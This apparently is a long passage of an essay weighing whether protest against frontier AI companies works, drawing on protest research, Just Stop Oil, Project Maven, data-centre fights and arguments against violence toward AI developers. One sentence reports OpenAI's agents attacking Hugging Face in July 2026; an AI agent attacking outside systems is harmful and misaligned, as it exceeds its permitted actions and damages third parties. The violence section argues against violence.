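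Violent protest had an effect of *d* = -0.04 (95% confidence interval -0.19 to 0.12), which is indistinguishable from no effect. In these experiments, violent protest lacked the benefit of nonviolent protest but didn't clearly turn people against the cause. Wasow's estimate for 1968 is much more negative, perhaps because reading about an imaginary riot is less frightening than living near a real one. The figure for nonviolent protest may be somewhat too high, because published studies reported larger effects than dissertations and conference papers did.

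People seem to prefer nonviolence mainly on principle. Dahlum's *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance* reports a survey experiment with more than 5,000 people in 33 countries. A movement drew much more support when its tactics were nonviolent rather than violent, and respondents' moral commitment to nonviolence explained this better than the belief that it works. Activists are therefore unlikely to persuade many people to support violence by arguing that it would be effective.

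*Third Parties Are Supportive of Social Movement's Use of Violence*, by Orazani, Wohl and Leidner, however, reports experiments in which onlookers were more willing to support a movement's violence if the movement had first tried nonviolence and failed. They may still have opposed the violence overall, and the story they were given told them that nonviolence had failed. An AI activist in late 2026 would have to convince onlookers of that while governments and companies were publicly debating how to restrain AI.

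### The activist's dilemma

Breaking the law can get a small protest group into the news, but it can also make people dislike the group. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff named this problem in *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020). In six experiments, participants learned about movements that used milder or more extreme tactics. The movements included campaigns for animal rights, against Donald Trump and against abortion, and the extreme tactics included blocking highways and vandalising property.

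In six experiments by Feinberg and colleagues, participants supported a movement less when it used more extreme tactics, mostly because they identified less with the activists. This happened largely regardless of the participants' politics. In five of the experiments, they also supported the cause itself less. The researchers didn't test whether extreme tactics win attention, and relied on earlier research for that claim.

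Just Stop Oil, whose supporters blocked roads and threw soup at the glass over a Van Gogh, provides good evidence that disruptive protests attract press coverage. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, counted mentions of climate groups in the British press over three years. Just Stop Oil got more coverage than Extinction Rebellion in April 2023, even though Extinction Rebellion held a London march that month with at least a hundred times as many people as Just Stop Oil's largest protest.

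Much of this coverage did little for the cause. A news database classed articles about Just Stop Oil most often as "civil unrest", then as crime, and it filed almost as many under tennis as under climate change because the group had disrupted Wimbledon. About a third of the *Daily Mail*'s articles on the group contained the word "eco-zealots". But the protests also brought climate change to the attention of people who read only the sports pages. In July 2023, when Just Stop Oil disrupted several sporting events, 427 sports articles mentioned climate change, compared with a monthly average of 157.

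### The radical flank effect

An unpopular group can still help its movement if it makes other groups look reasonable. The radical flank effect is the effect of a movement's radical groups on support for its moderate ones, and it can be positive or negative. *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested this effect with 2,772 people in two online experiments, one about animal rights and the other about the climate.

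Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a radical one, even though the description of the moderate group stayed the same. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced this effect, but radical demands did not. A group that holds marches seems sensible compared with one that destroys property, and participants found it easier to identify with.

Ostarek and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect outside the laboratory by surveying 1,415 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, in November 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to identify more with Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental charity, and to support it more. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, because something else, such as following the news more closely, might explain both changes. Berglund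 and colleagues describe the support for the effect from surveys around real protests as very small.

In the AI protests, Stop AI would be the radical flank and PauseAI the moderate group. PauseAI bans illegal activity, so it is in a good position to benefit from the contrast. But the participants in these experiments read clear descriptions of two separate groups. Someone who half-hears a radio report about AI protesters chained to a door may not know that PauseAI and Stop AI are different organisations, and so blame PauseAI too.

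A benefit to moderates is also a poor reason to join the radicals. Simpson and colleagues measured support for a moderate group among people who had just read about it, and greater support of that kind is still far from a change in the law. Research on the armed wings of real campaigns found no direct benefit to the nonviolent side.

### When disruption hurts the group but spares the cause

The most useful recent experiment is a randomised trial in Britain that used real news articles. Vandeweerdt reports its preliminary results in *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*. The researchers collected mainstream news articles on disruptive environmental protests from the two years to October 2025 and picked 100 at random, giving more widely read articles a higher chance of selection. They compared 2,573 people who each read one article with 649 who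 read none.

| Measure | Without an article | Change after reading one |
|---|---|---|
| Named the environment as a top national problem | 13% | Up 13% |
| Supported three environmental policies on average | 47% | Up 3% |
| Saw themselves as environmentalists | 54% | Down 5% |
| Concern about climate change | Not given | No measurable change |

Vandeweerdt doesn't say whether these changes are percentage points or proportions of the starting figure, which makes a large difference for the first row. Either way, readers moved slightly towards the activists' policies and slightly away from the activists. Vandeweerdt suspects that many who stopped calling themselves environmentalists meant that they weren't like the people in the article. When the researchers asked 12 colleagues which result mattered more, six leaned towards policy support, one towards identity, and five couldn't say.

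Other climate research from these years had similar findings. Berglund and colleagues conclude that Just Stop Oil didn't turn the public or policymakers against Britain's net zero emissions target, and that it helped make new oil and gas licences a political issue. The group's effect on support for the climate movement was less clear. Climatebase's *The climate activists dilemma* describes a psychological study in which extreme protests lowered support for the movement but raised concern about the climate. Thomas-Walters, Scheuch and colleagues (2025) reviewed 50 studies in *The Impacts of Climate Activism* and found strong evidence that activism shifts public opinion and media coverage in its favour, though this depends on the context and the tactics. They found moderate evidence that it changes votes.

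These findings conflict with those of Feinberg and colleagues, whose participants usually turned against both the movement and its cause. Nobody has established why the results differ, but the British evidence suggests some conditions under which people can protest without reducing support for their cause.

Unpopular protesters are less likely to turn people against a cause when people already have a view on the issue. Awareness of climate change in Britain was very high before Just Stop Oil existed, and someone who has worried about the climate for ten years is unlikely to stop because a protester delayed a tennis match. The same is true when people can support the demand without siding with the protesters. A voter can favour an end to new oil licences while despising Just Stop Oil, since several respectable charities and a major political party want much the same thing.

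A protest's negative effects on public opinion may also fade with time. Social Change Lab surveyed the British public about Animal Rising, an animal rights group that delayed the Grand National horse race in April 2023. Shortly afterwards, people who had heard more about the protest tended to have less sympathetic attitudes towards animals, but this association had faded six months later. A movement can probably recover more easily from one unpopular protest than from weekly ones.

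News coverage of a protest might also affect public opinion, but researchers disagree on how much. A *Study of the month* post on Climate Matters, a University of Hamburg blog, concludes from two other studies that the form of a protest and the quality of its coverage both shape public opinion. In Vandeweerdt's trial, the activists' actions and the article's description of them made few detectable differences.

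Even if disruption doesn't reduce support for the cause, it may lead to harsher laws and sentences. In July 2024 a judge sentenced five Just Stop Oil activists to between four and five years in prison. Berglund and colleagues treat repression as a separate way for a protest to be counterproductive, and they were unsure how much of it Just Stop Oil had caused. The group ended its disruptive protests in 2025 and claimed victory on new oil and gas licences, but its activists had gone to prison during the campaign.

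### Applying the evidence to AI protest

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on how protests against AI companies affect public opinion. Social Change Lab has studied AI advocacy and concluded in 2025 that most of it was "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public energy", as quoted in Transformer. This assesses strategy and doesn't measure what any protest achieved. Tests of campaign messages can show which arguments people find persuasive, but not how they react to protests. Someone who agrees with a leaflet about superintelligence may still be annoyed by a protester who chains a door.

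A suitable experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could copy the British trial with real articles about the November 2026 arrests at Anthropic, Elliot Callender's hunger strike and a lawful march, then ask readers what they think of PauseAI, Stop AI and a ban on superintelligence. They couldn't use rainfall to estimate the protests' effects, because that method requires protests on the same day in hundreds of places and AI protesters have gathered in only a few cities.

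For now, the evidence on how AI protests might affect opinion and votes has to come from other movements, and it applies better to marches than to blockades. The studies that use rain all cover enormous national events. The Tea Party held rallies in 542 counties on one day, with an average of 815 people per county. PauseAI's largest rally drew about 1,000 people, roughly the turnout in one of those counties. If the Tea Party's ratio of votes to protesters applied, that rally would eventually produce about 12,600 votes, which could decide a close local race but would rarely matter nationally.

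The ratio may not apply to AI protests, because Tea Party supporters could express their anger by voting Republican. AI protesters have no such party, and a voter who fears superintelligence may struggle to find out which candidate would do more about it. The Tea Party also mobilised conservatives around familiar complaints about tax, whereas a permanent ban on superintelligence is a new and fairly radical demand. Protests for demands that most people find extreme might work less well or backfire, and the studies of large marches can't rule this out.

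Public opinion is also less settled on AI than on climate change. Many Americans tell pollsters that they worry about AI, but few have spent years thinking about recursive self-improvement. If settled opinions kept Just Stop Oil's unpopularity from hurting the climate cause, the AI cause has less protection. Some people may first hear about the risk of extinction from AI because of a blockade, and they may judge the idea by the protesters. The blockade may also get them to consider the idea, which is a larger benefit for an unfamiliar issue than for a familiar one. Existing research doesn't show which effect would be stronger.

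Protest may also take effect too slowly to matter to someone who expects superintelligence within three years. The Tea Party's effect on votes appeared after 18 months, which would be soon enough. But the difference in carbon monoxide that Hungerman and Moorthy linked to Earth Day became clear only in the mid-1970s, several years after the event.

Small blockades are the tactic researchers know least about. Just Stop Oil is the closest comparison, but it mostly disrupted things the public used or enjoyed, such as roads, museums and sport. Protesters who block an AI company's lobby delay its staff and almost nobody else, so they will probably anger fewer people than Just Stop Oil did and get much less attention.

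## Whether protest can change what AI companies do

Protest could slow AI development, or make it safer, in three ways. Protesters can obstruct the work directly, pressure a company until it changes course, or persuade a government to restrain every company. A sit-in in an AI company's lobby might do a little of each, but the three approaches have very different chances of success.

### How much delay a blockade buys

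Obstruction achieves less than it seems to because of substitution, which means that other companies or researchers do the work that a stopped company or person would have done. A simple formula gives a sense of the scale:

delay = s × t × (1 − r)

Here *s* is the company's share of progress at the frontier, *t* is how long its work stops, and *r* is the proportion of the lost work that others replace. As an invented example, suppose that a company accounts for a quarter of frontier progress (s = 0.25), protesters stop its work for one day, and rivals replace 80% of the lost work (r = 0.8). The company would have contributed six hours of that day's progress, and rivals would replace all but a fifth of it, so the blockade would delay the frontier by 72 minutes. On the same assumptions, protesters would have to keep the company closed for 20 years to delay the frontier by one year.

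The delay would probably be shorter than 72 minutes, because a blocked lobby doesn't interrupt a training run in a distant data centre and many employees can work from home. If the blockade stopped only a tenth of the company's work that day, the delay would be about seven minutes. *r* can also be greater than 1. Rivals who saw a chance to overtake the blocked company might work harder and replace 110% of the lost work, in which case the blockade would move the frontier forward by 36 minutes.

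Substitution can also undo a whole company's decision. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a supply chain risk. OpenAI and Google were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly 1,000 of their employees signed an open letter urging both companies to resist the military's pressure. The signers were in effect trying to lower *r*, which a blockade of a single company cannot do.

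### Whether only a worldwide rule would help

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence since the early 2000s, takes this reasoning further in his April essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026). He argues that a superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so driving AI companies out of one city or country protects nobody who lives there. Shutting down one company would also leave others to continue its work. Specialised chips are scarce, and Nvidia, which designs most of them, sells as many as it can supply, so other companies would buy the chips meant for the closed company and hire its researchers. Yudkowsky thinks that if Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, which he runs, Google would replace him.

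Yudkowsky concludes that stopping 5% of AI research wouldn't save 5% of lives, because "we end up 100% dead after slightly more time". On this view, partial efforts against superintelligence don't add up as efforts against climate change do. By the formula, removing 5% of frontier research for a year, with no substitution at all, would gain about 18 days. Yudkowsky expects even less, because many discoveries have to come one after another, and extra researchers can't speed up that sequence much. He therefore wants an international treaty that would confine the most powerful chips to a limited number of supervised data centres. (He also uses the argument against unlawful violence.)

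The argument works well against blockades, but it is weaker as a case against all partial measures. Extinction is all or nothing, but a partial measure could still make it less likely. An extra six months could help if researchers are making progress on controlling AI or diplomats are negotiating a treaty. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone would find a way to control superintelligence in that time. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% presumably thinks that people may well find one, and so has more reason than he does to value a delay.

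A rule that covers only part of the world can also cause a far longer delay than a blockade. Suppose an American law halted companies responsible for 80% of frontier progress for a year, and companies elsewhere replaced 30% of the lost work. The delay would be about 204 days. These numbers are invented too, and the true value of *r* might be much higher if the law drove researchers and chips abroad.

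Partial measures can also grow into broader ones. Yudkowsky says he was asked about a proposed national ban on new data centres and answered that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre in another country. The proposal's backers later added a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules. This supports the usual reply to Yudkowsky, that local victories gain time and build the coalition a treaty would need. But the reply applies only to victories that leave something to build on, such as a law, an organisation or new supporters. If police clear a blockade and staff go back to work, the protesters have gained at most some attention.

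### Project Maven and other campaigns against companies

Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is the best-known case of protest changing an AI company's plans. In March 2018, news broke that Google was helping the US Department of Defense analyse drone footage with AI. By April, 3,000 employees had signed a letter opposing the work, as Belfield (2020) recounts in *Activism by the AI Community*. More than 4,000 eventually signed, and several resigned. In June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019, and it published principles against designing AI for weapons. That October, it also dropped out of bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

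The employees changed what Google did, but they didn't end Project Maven. By 2026 the system was Palantir's, and it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Google itself was growing closer to the Pentagon again by 2021, according to Wired. Employees who wanted no part in building weapons could still count the protest as a success, but not those who wanted to keep the technology from the military. Like the second group, people who fear extinction from AI need more than one company's withdrawal.

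Google's employees had less success with Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. Hundreds of workers have campaigned against it since 2021. The contract bars the companies from halting the service in response to a boycott, so Google couldn't simply let it lapse as it had with Maven.

Both cases are among the 43 compared in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026). The paper covers challenges to AI systems and the organisations behind them, including lawsuits, strikes, protests and complaints to regulators. Five of the cases show the range of results.

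| Campaign | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Google employees, Project Maven, 2018 | End a military contract | Google didn't renew it |
| Google and Amazon workers, Project Nimbus, from 2021 | End a government contract | The contract continues |
| Open letter to AI developers, 2023 | Pause training of the most powerful models for six months | No pause |
| Families and campaigners, Character.AI, 2024–2025 | Protect teenagers from harmful chatbots | The company ended open-ended chats for under-18s |
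| Guido Reichstadter's hunger strike, 2025 | Halt Anthropic's race towards more powerful AI | No response |

Pi and colleagues identified five things that affected the outcome: whether people could trace a tangible harm to a particular organisation, how broad and visible the coalition was, how much the organisation would lose by giving way, whether anyone could enforce a change, and how campaigners framed the problem. Strength in one didn't make up for weakness in another. When British students protested in 2020 against an algorithm that had downgraded nearly 40% of A-level results, the government gave way within days. The harm was obvious, and the grades teachers had already assessed were an easy alternative.

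Campaigns to halt frontier AI are weak on several of these points. The harm they fear lies in the future, and their demand threatens the companies' main business. Pi and colleagues found the same weaknesses in the 2023 pause letter, which failed despite thousands of signatures. They suggest that such campaigners should first collect evidence and press for procedural safeguards. For AI protesters, that might mean demanding outside tests, or prompt publication of every incident in which a company loses control of a system. This is good advice for people who have time, but it will frustrate anyone who expects the decisive harm to leave no chance to act afterward.

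The study can't show how often such campaigns succeed, because Pi and colleagues chose cases for their variety and relied on public sources. A company that quietly dropped a project after private complaints wouldn't appear. Formal victories also don't always last. In 2017 Idaho agreed to replace an algorithm that set the budgets for disabled people's care, but it still hadn't fully done so in 2026.

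Tangible harm can change what AI companies do faster than protest has. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Sam Altman said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). No blockade or hunger strike is known to have caused even a brief pause. Protesters can't and shouldn't cause such incidents, but they can prepare a specific demand for the next one.

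### Whether insiders have more leverage

Employees can withhold work a company needs, which few outside protesters can do. Belfield attributes the successes of AI workers in the 2010s largely to a shortage of skilled researchers, and quotes Hassabis saying in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around". Management found such people hard to replace, and couldn't keep a research laboratory running with only a few staff. Collective action increased this power. In November 2018, 20,000 Google employees and contractors walked out for a day over sexual harassment, which helped to end the company's practice of forcing full-time staff to settle disputes in private arbitration.

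Employee protest has weaknesses too. Few employees belong to a union, and many have signed agreements that limit what they can say in public, even after they leave. They also have to fight each project separately. Two Google employees who opposed a censored search engine for China called relying on staff to do this "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". This request responds to the problem of substitution. A company that slows down alone expects its rivals to overtake it, while a slowdown that binds all of them would leave their relative positions roughly unchanged. Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma,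 in which everyone might do better by cooperating but each does better individually by refusing.

Senior figures at the companies signed the employees' open letter, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. OpenAI also endorsed the idea, saying in a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that AI development may at some point speed up so much that the world will need to pace it. Managers could agree easily partly because the letter didn't ask them to slow anything down yet. Campaigners can still cite this support if the companies later oppose a law that would create tools for pacing AI development.

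Jacob Coxon instead announced his resignation, on 8 September 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and left two months before his shares in the company would have vested, as he told Axios in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026). Leaving before then made it somewhat harder to dismiss his warning as marketing, although he still held shares in OpenAI. He warned about incentives and didn't expose any particular wrongdoing. He said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to beat its competitors, but feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners".

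Coxon's departure had its effect through publicity, since Anthropic employs many other researchers and losing one can't have slowed its research much. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). Few protests by outsiders have reached nearly as many people, probably because readers assumed that someone who had built these systems knew what he was talking about.

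Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct about the danger, but stayed in his job. He said Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. Economists call resigning "exit" and speaking up from inside "voice". An employee can resign only once, and a company that loses its most worried staff may become more reckless. But an employee who stays gives the company skill and credibility, and may get nothing in return. Hubinger's frankness would have been much less striking from an outsider, which is a point in favour of staying, at least for people willing to speak as openly as he did.

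Insiders have more leverage than outsiders over what a single company does. They have gotten companies to end a contract or a workplace policy, but they haven't yet persuaded a frontier company to stop building more powerful models. Their leverage may also be shrinking. *Pacing the Frontier* says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A walkout by researchers would disrupt a company much less if AI systems could continue the work without them.

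Protesters can strengthen insiders' position even when the company ignores the protest. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, an essay about American attitudes, argues that people find it easier to speak out when they expect the public to welcome what they say. Coxon later stood with the protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters. But protesters could weaken insiders' position if they treated every employee as an enemy.

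### The campaign against genetically modified crops

Protesters who want every company to stop at once need governments to act. The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops shows that protesters can sometimes succeed against a powerful industry, even without a disaster to prove them right.

In the early 1990s, few Europeans knew or cared about GM crops. The first shipments arrived in 1996, the same month a crisis over mad cow disease broke out, and in February 1997 scientists announced the cloning of Dolly the sheep. Neither mad cow disease nor Dolly had much to do with GM crops, but both made people more suspicious of what scientists were doing to food. Activists took advantage of this suspicion, though their protests were mostly small. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 33% to 51% in Britain and from 46% to 65% in France.

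Policy changes followed quickly. Several countries banned crops that the European Union had approved, and the major supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their products between March 1998 and the spring of 1999. In June 1999, five governments refused to approve any new GM crops, which amounted to a moratorium across the Union. Some activists also destroyed test crops, and field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002. The destruction made trials more expensive to guard, but the moratorium probably explains much of the fall, since companies have little reason to test crops they can't sell.

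AI protesters have some of the same advantages as the campaign against GM food. The public is already uneasy, a few people can get into the news, and an unexpected event could change the public mood within months. But Green parties in several European governments sympathised with the GM campaign, whereas no governing party in the United States or Britain supports a halt to frontier AI. GM food also offered shoppers almost nothing they would miss, while many people use AI every day. A ban on more powerful models wouldn't have to take away the ones they already have, though.

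Whether development can continue elsewhere matters more than any of these differences. By 2018, farmers grew less than 0.1 million hectares of GM crops in Europe and more than 70 million in the United States. The European campaign still succeeded, because its supporters mainly wanted to keep GM crops out of their own fields and shops. A European ban on frontier AI that left American companies free to continue would do little for anyone who fears extinction.

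The campaign's spread from country to country is more encouraging. After national bans left Europe with different rules in different countries, the biotechnology companies themselves began to support common European ones. AI companies facing a different law in every American state might likewise come to prefer a single federal law, though they would lobby for a weak one.

### Data centres

Opponents of data centres have won more fights than any other movement against the AI industry in the United States. Pi and colleagues describe one in Peculiar, a small town in Missouri, where residents learned in early 2024 of a plan for a $1.5 billion data centre. Non-disclosure agreements prevented elected representatives from telling them the details. A resident of Chesterton, Indiana, who had helped defeat a similar project there, shared her campaign materials with them. That October the town's governing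 board removed data centres from its list of permitted land uses, which ended the project.

Such opposition had spread widely by November 2026. According to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), Americans voted on 3 November on 41 local measures, most of them to restrict data centres, in 10 states, and sided against the industry in nearly every one. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

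These results show that ordinary people can lawfully stop a very large company from building in their town, but not that voters want to stop superintelligence. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution. A company could meet all three objections by paying for its own power, recycling its water and using cleaner generators, and still train the same model. It could also build in one of the thousands of towns that haven't voted. Yudkowsky makes this point when he says that land isn't what limits AI.

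Local opposition might slow AI a little if it became common enough to make building anywhere slow and expensive. *Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful* calls this friction and argues that it works even when particular measures fail, because companies come to expect trouble and may spend more on safety, or at least on looking safe. It also acknowledges that hostility can backfire, for example by pushing companies to hide their work. Nobody has measured whether or by how much all the blocked projects together have delayed frontier AI.

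Campaigners would gain more from a coalition in which people who oppose data centres also support limits on frontier models. Experiments with campaign messages suggest that such a coalition would be hard to build around extinction. For *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Warnings about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that campaigners should start with everyday harms, which would make AI a more important political issue and so create demand for regulation.

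That may be right about recruitment, but a movement tends to get the laws its members care about. People who joined to protect their children from chatbots may stop protesting once companies check users' ages. Organisers who fear extinction would have to persuade them to continue, which would be much easier if the organisers had been open about their own reasons from the start.

### What protest can cost the movement

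People who work on AI policy from the inside worry that protest will close doors to them. The writer Anton Leicht argued in 2025 that a popular movement "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters", as Transformer reported. An official who has seen a news report about chained doors may be less willing to meet anyone who talks about extinction. The fear is plausible, but evidence for it in AI policy is thin, and experience elsewhere is mixed. Insulate Britain blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes, and the public disliked it. The group declared that its campaign had failed, yet Social Change Lab credits it with making home insulation a far more prominent issue, which helped moderate groups to win changes in policy. (Radical groups can also make moderate ones more popular by contrast.)

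A movement can limit this damage by having some people meet legislators and others sit in doorways. Someone who does both risks the access to legislators that colleagues have spent years building. Each group can be honest about its disagreements with the other.

The movement would suffer more lasting harm if AI safety became the cause of one political party. Felix De Simone, an organiser at PauseAI US, told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in the United States and that the movement must avoid this "at all costs". Sanders's support brings attention and perhaps a bill, but it may also lead some conservatives to see a ban on superintelligence as a left-wing idea. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's executive order on AI, which shows how easily one party can undo what the other has done. Limits on frontier AI would have to survive many changes of government, so a campaign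 that gained a million supporters in one party but made the other hostile could end up further from its goal.

Companies can also weaken protest by saying nothing, as Anthropic did during Reichstadter's fast, or by offering a small concession and delaying the rest. Oil companies spent heavily on green advertising from the 1990s while continuing to sell oil, and an AI company's promise to slow down when the time comes could serve the same purpose. Campaigners get more from such promises when they ask for a date, a measurable threshold and someone outside the company to check.

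Protest may also lead companies to monitor activists. The alleged threat behind OpenAI's lockdown in 2025 and the attack on Altman's home in 2026 give AI companies good reason to watch for people who might be dangerous. But if a company also tracked peaceful campaigners, its employees might become afraid to talk to them. Protesters would then lose touch with the people who have the most influence over what the company does.

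## Violence against people

After the threat scare at OpenAI in November 2025 and the attack on Sam Altman's home in April 2026, critics argued that anyone who really expects AI to cause extinction should consider violence justified. This argument fails even if one accepts the protesters' view of the danger, although some common replies to it are weaker than they seem.

### The threat scare and the April attack

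Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, had often publicly committed himself to nonviolence. According to the group, he assaulted a member who refused to let him buy a weapon with the group's money, and made statements that led others to fear for AI company employees. Two days later he vanished from his apartment. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that callers told police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people". The company told its staff to shelter in place. Police also heard about a man making threats near one of the offices, but according to City Journal it was unclear whether this was Kirchner.

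Before dawn on 10 April, someone threw a firebomb at Altman's home. It set fire to a gate but hurt nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, which he had allegedly threatened to burn down. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026), prosecutors allege that he meant to kill the people in the house and have charged him with two counts of attempted murder and several other felonies. He also faces federal charges.

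Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty in May. His lawyer, Diamond Ward, had called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). Ward later said that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that on 8 July a judge scheduled the preliminary hearing for 19 August. A preliminary hearing determines whether there is enough evidence for a trial.

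The suspect had some contact with both protest groups. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public online forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators warned him about an ambiguous one. He had no role in PauseAI and attended none of its events. Stop AI said that he had joined its forum and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" When someone told him that it would, he stopped posting.

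Both groups condemned the attack. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, also condemned it, calling it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote at the end of his April essay on superintelligence that he hoped to save everyone, "Sam Altman too".

### The argument from stakes

Some critics accept that these condemnations are sincere but think them inconsistent with the movement's beliefs. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology* claims that people who expect AI to end civilisation have an ideology with "no logical ceiling on justified action", and asks what they will do if democracy proves too slow. The argument it attributes to them goes roughly like this:

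1. Extinction would be so bad that even a tiny reduction in its likelihood is worth more than a few lives.
2. Violence against people who build AI has some chance of preventing extinction.
3. Nothing less harmful would work as well.
4. People may do whatever has the best expected results.
5. So people may use violence against those who build AI.

Many people who fear extinction accept the first premise in some form. The second is probably true, but only because almost anything has some chance of preventing extinction. It leaves out the chance that violence would help cause extinction, so the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The third premise is doubtful while lawful efforts continue, and the fourth is a controversial moral theory that many AI protesters don't hold.

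### Why large stakes don't settle it

A formula makes the gap in the argument easier to see:

expected lives saved = N × (d − h) − v

*N* is the number of people who would die in an extinction, *d* is how much an attack lowers the probability of extinction, *h* is how much it raises that probability, and *v* is the number of people the attack kills. As an invented example, suppose an attack would lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points (*d*) by delaying AI, but raise it by 0.1 percentage points (*h*) because governments, companies and safety advocates would cooperate less. With eight billion people alive (*N*), the delay would save 800,000 lives in expectation, and the reduced cooperation would cause eight million deaths. The attack would therefore cause a net 7.2 million deaths in expectation, in addition to the *v* people it kills directly.

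Raising the stakes doesn't strengthen the case for violence. If *N* also included future generations and were a thousand times larger, the expected loss would be a thousand times larger too. A large *N* can make the victims seem insignificant, but it can't make a harmful act helpful. Anyone defending violence by its results has to show that *d* is greater than *h*, and describing how terrible extinction would be doesn't show that.

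Focusing on a "small chance of success" also obscures the more likely outcomes. An attack with a 1% chance of working has a 99% chance of producing only victims and a backlash.

Violence against AI developers would probably not delay AI much, because other people and companies would take over the work of anyone who was hurt. Yudkowsky's *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* compares such violence to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which doesn't work however desperate the parent is. A reader objected that this misses how an attacker might think, because AI executives have some influence over AI, while puppies have none over cancer. The reader suggested comparing the attacker to a parent who kills smokers to stop a daughter's cancer from coming back. Smoking does cause cancer, but killing smokers would not help the daughter.

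Violence on a much larger scale might be harder to work around, but it would require many people to agree to mass murder and keep it secret. That is far less realistic than a treaty, because diplomats can negotiate in the open and legislatures can start with modest laws. If such violence did happen, the governments needed for a treaty would be hunting the treaty's supporters.

The argument that violence would raise the risk is plausible but rests mostly on prediction. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* lists 18 reasons to expect violence to backfire. China, for example, would probably stop dealing with any movement linked to violence, and governments might treat AI safety as a security threat and make decisions about it in secret. Frightened company leaders might rush to finish their work. The essay offers no data for any of this, and a few of its predictions are too confident.

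The attack on Altman's home didn't permanently brand the whole movement as extremist, although one of those predictions was that a single violent act probably would. PauseAI's British campaign grew rapidly that September, and by November politicians and company heads were proposing limits on AI. But the attack hurt nobody and the movement condemned it immediately, so the reaction to a death could have been very different.

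The essay is more convincing about people inside the companies. Outsiders who want a slowdown need the support of employees like those who signed *Pacing the Frontier*. An employee who fears for their family's safety is less likely to sign such a letter, and colleagues may start to see anyone who does as disloyal. Research on terrorist groups and the 1968 riots also gives little reason to think violence would help.

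These arguments may not persuade someone who thinks extinction is almost certain and so sees nothing to lose. But *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* points out that even raising the risk from 98% to 99% would be catastrophic. With eight billion people alive, that increase amounts to 80 million additional expected deaths.

A reader of *Terrorism is bad actually*, an AI safety supporter's essay against violence, raised a harder version of this argument, asking whether violence could at least give the people one loves "a month or two of normalcy" if international cooperation is hopeless and the end is near. Nobody has given a good reason to think it could. The argument also requires near-certainty about when superintelligence will arrive, what it will do and whether governments will act, and anyone who acted on it would be killing other people on the basis of that certainty.

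### Constraints against killing

Even if violence did slightly reduce the risk of extinction, it could still be wrong. Suppose a surgeon could save five dying patients by secretly killing a healthy visitor and transplanting his organs. More people would live, but nearly everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it. Philosophers call this kind of limit a constraint, meaning a rule against treating people in certain ways even when doing so would produce better results overall.

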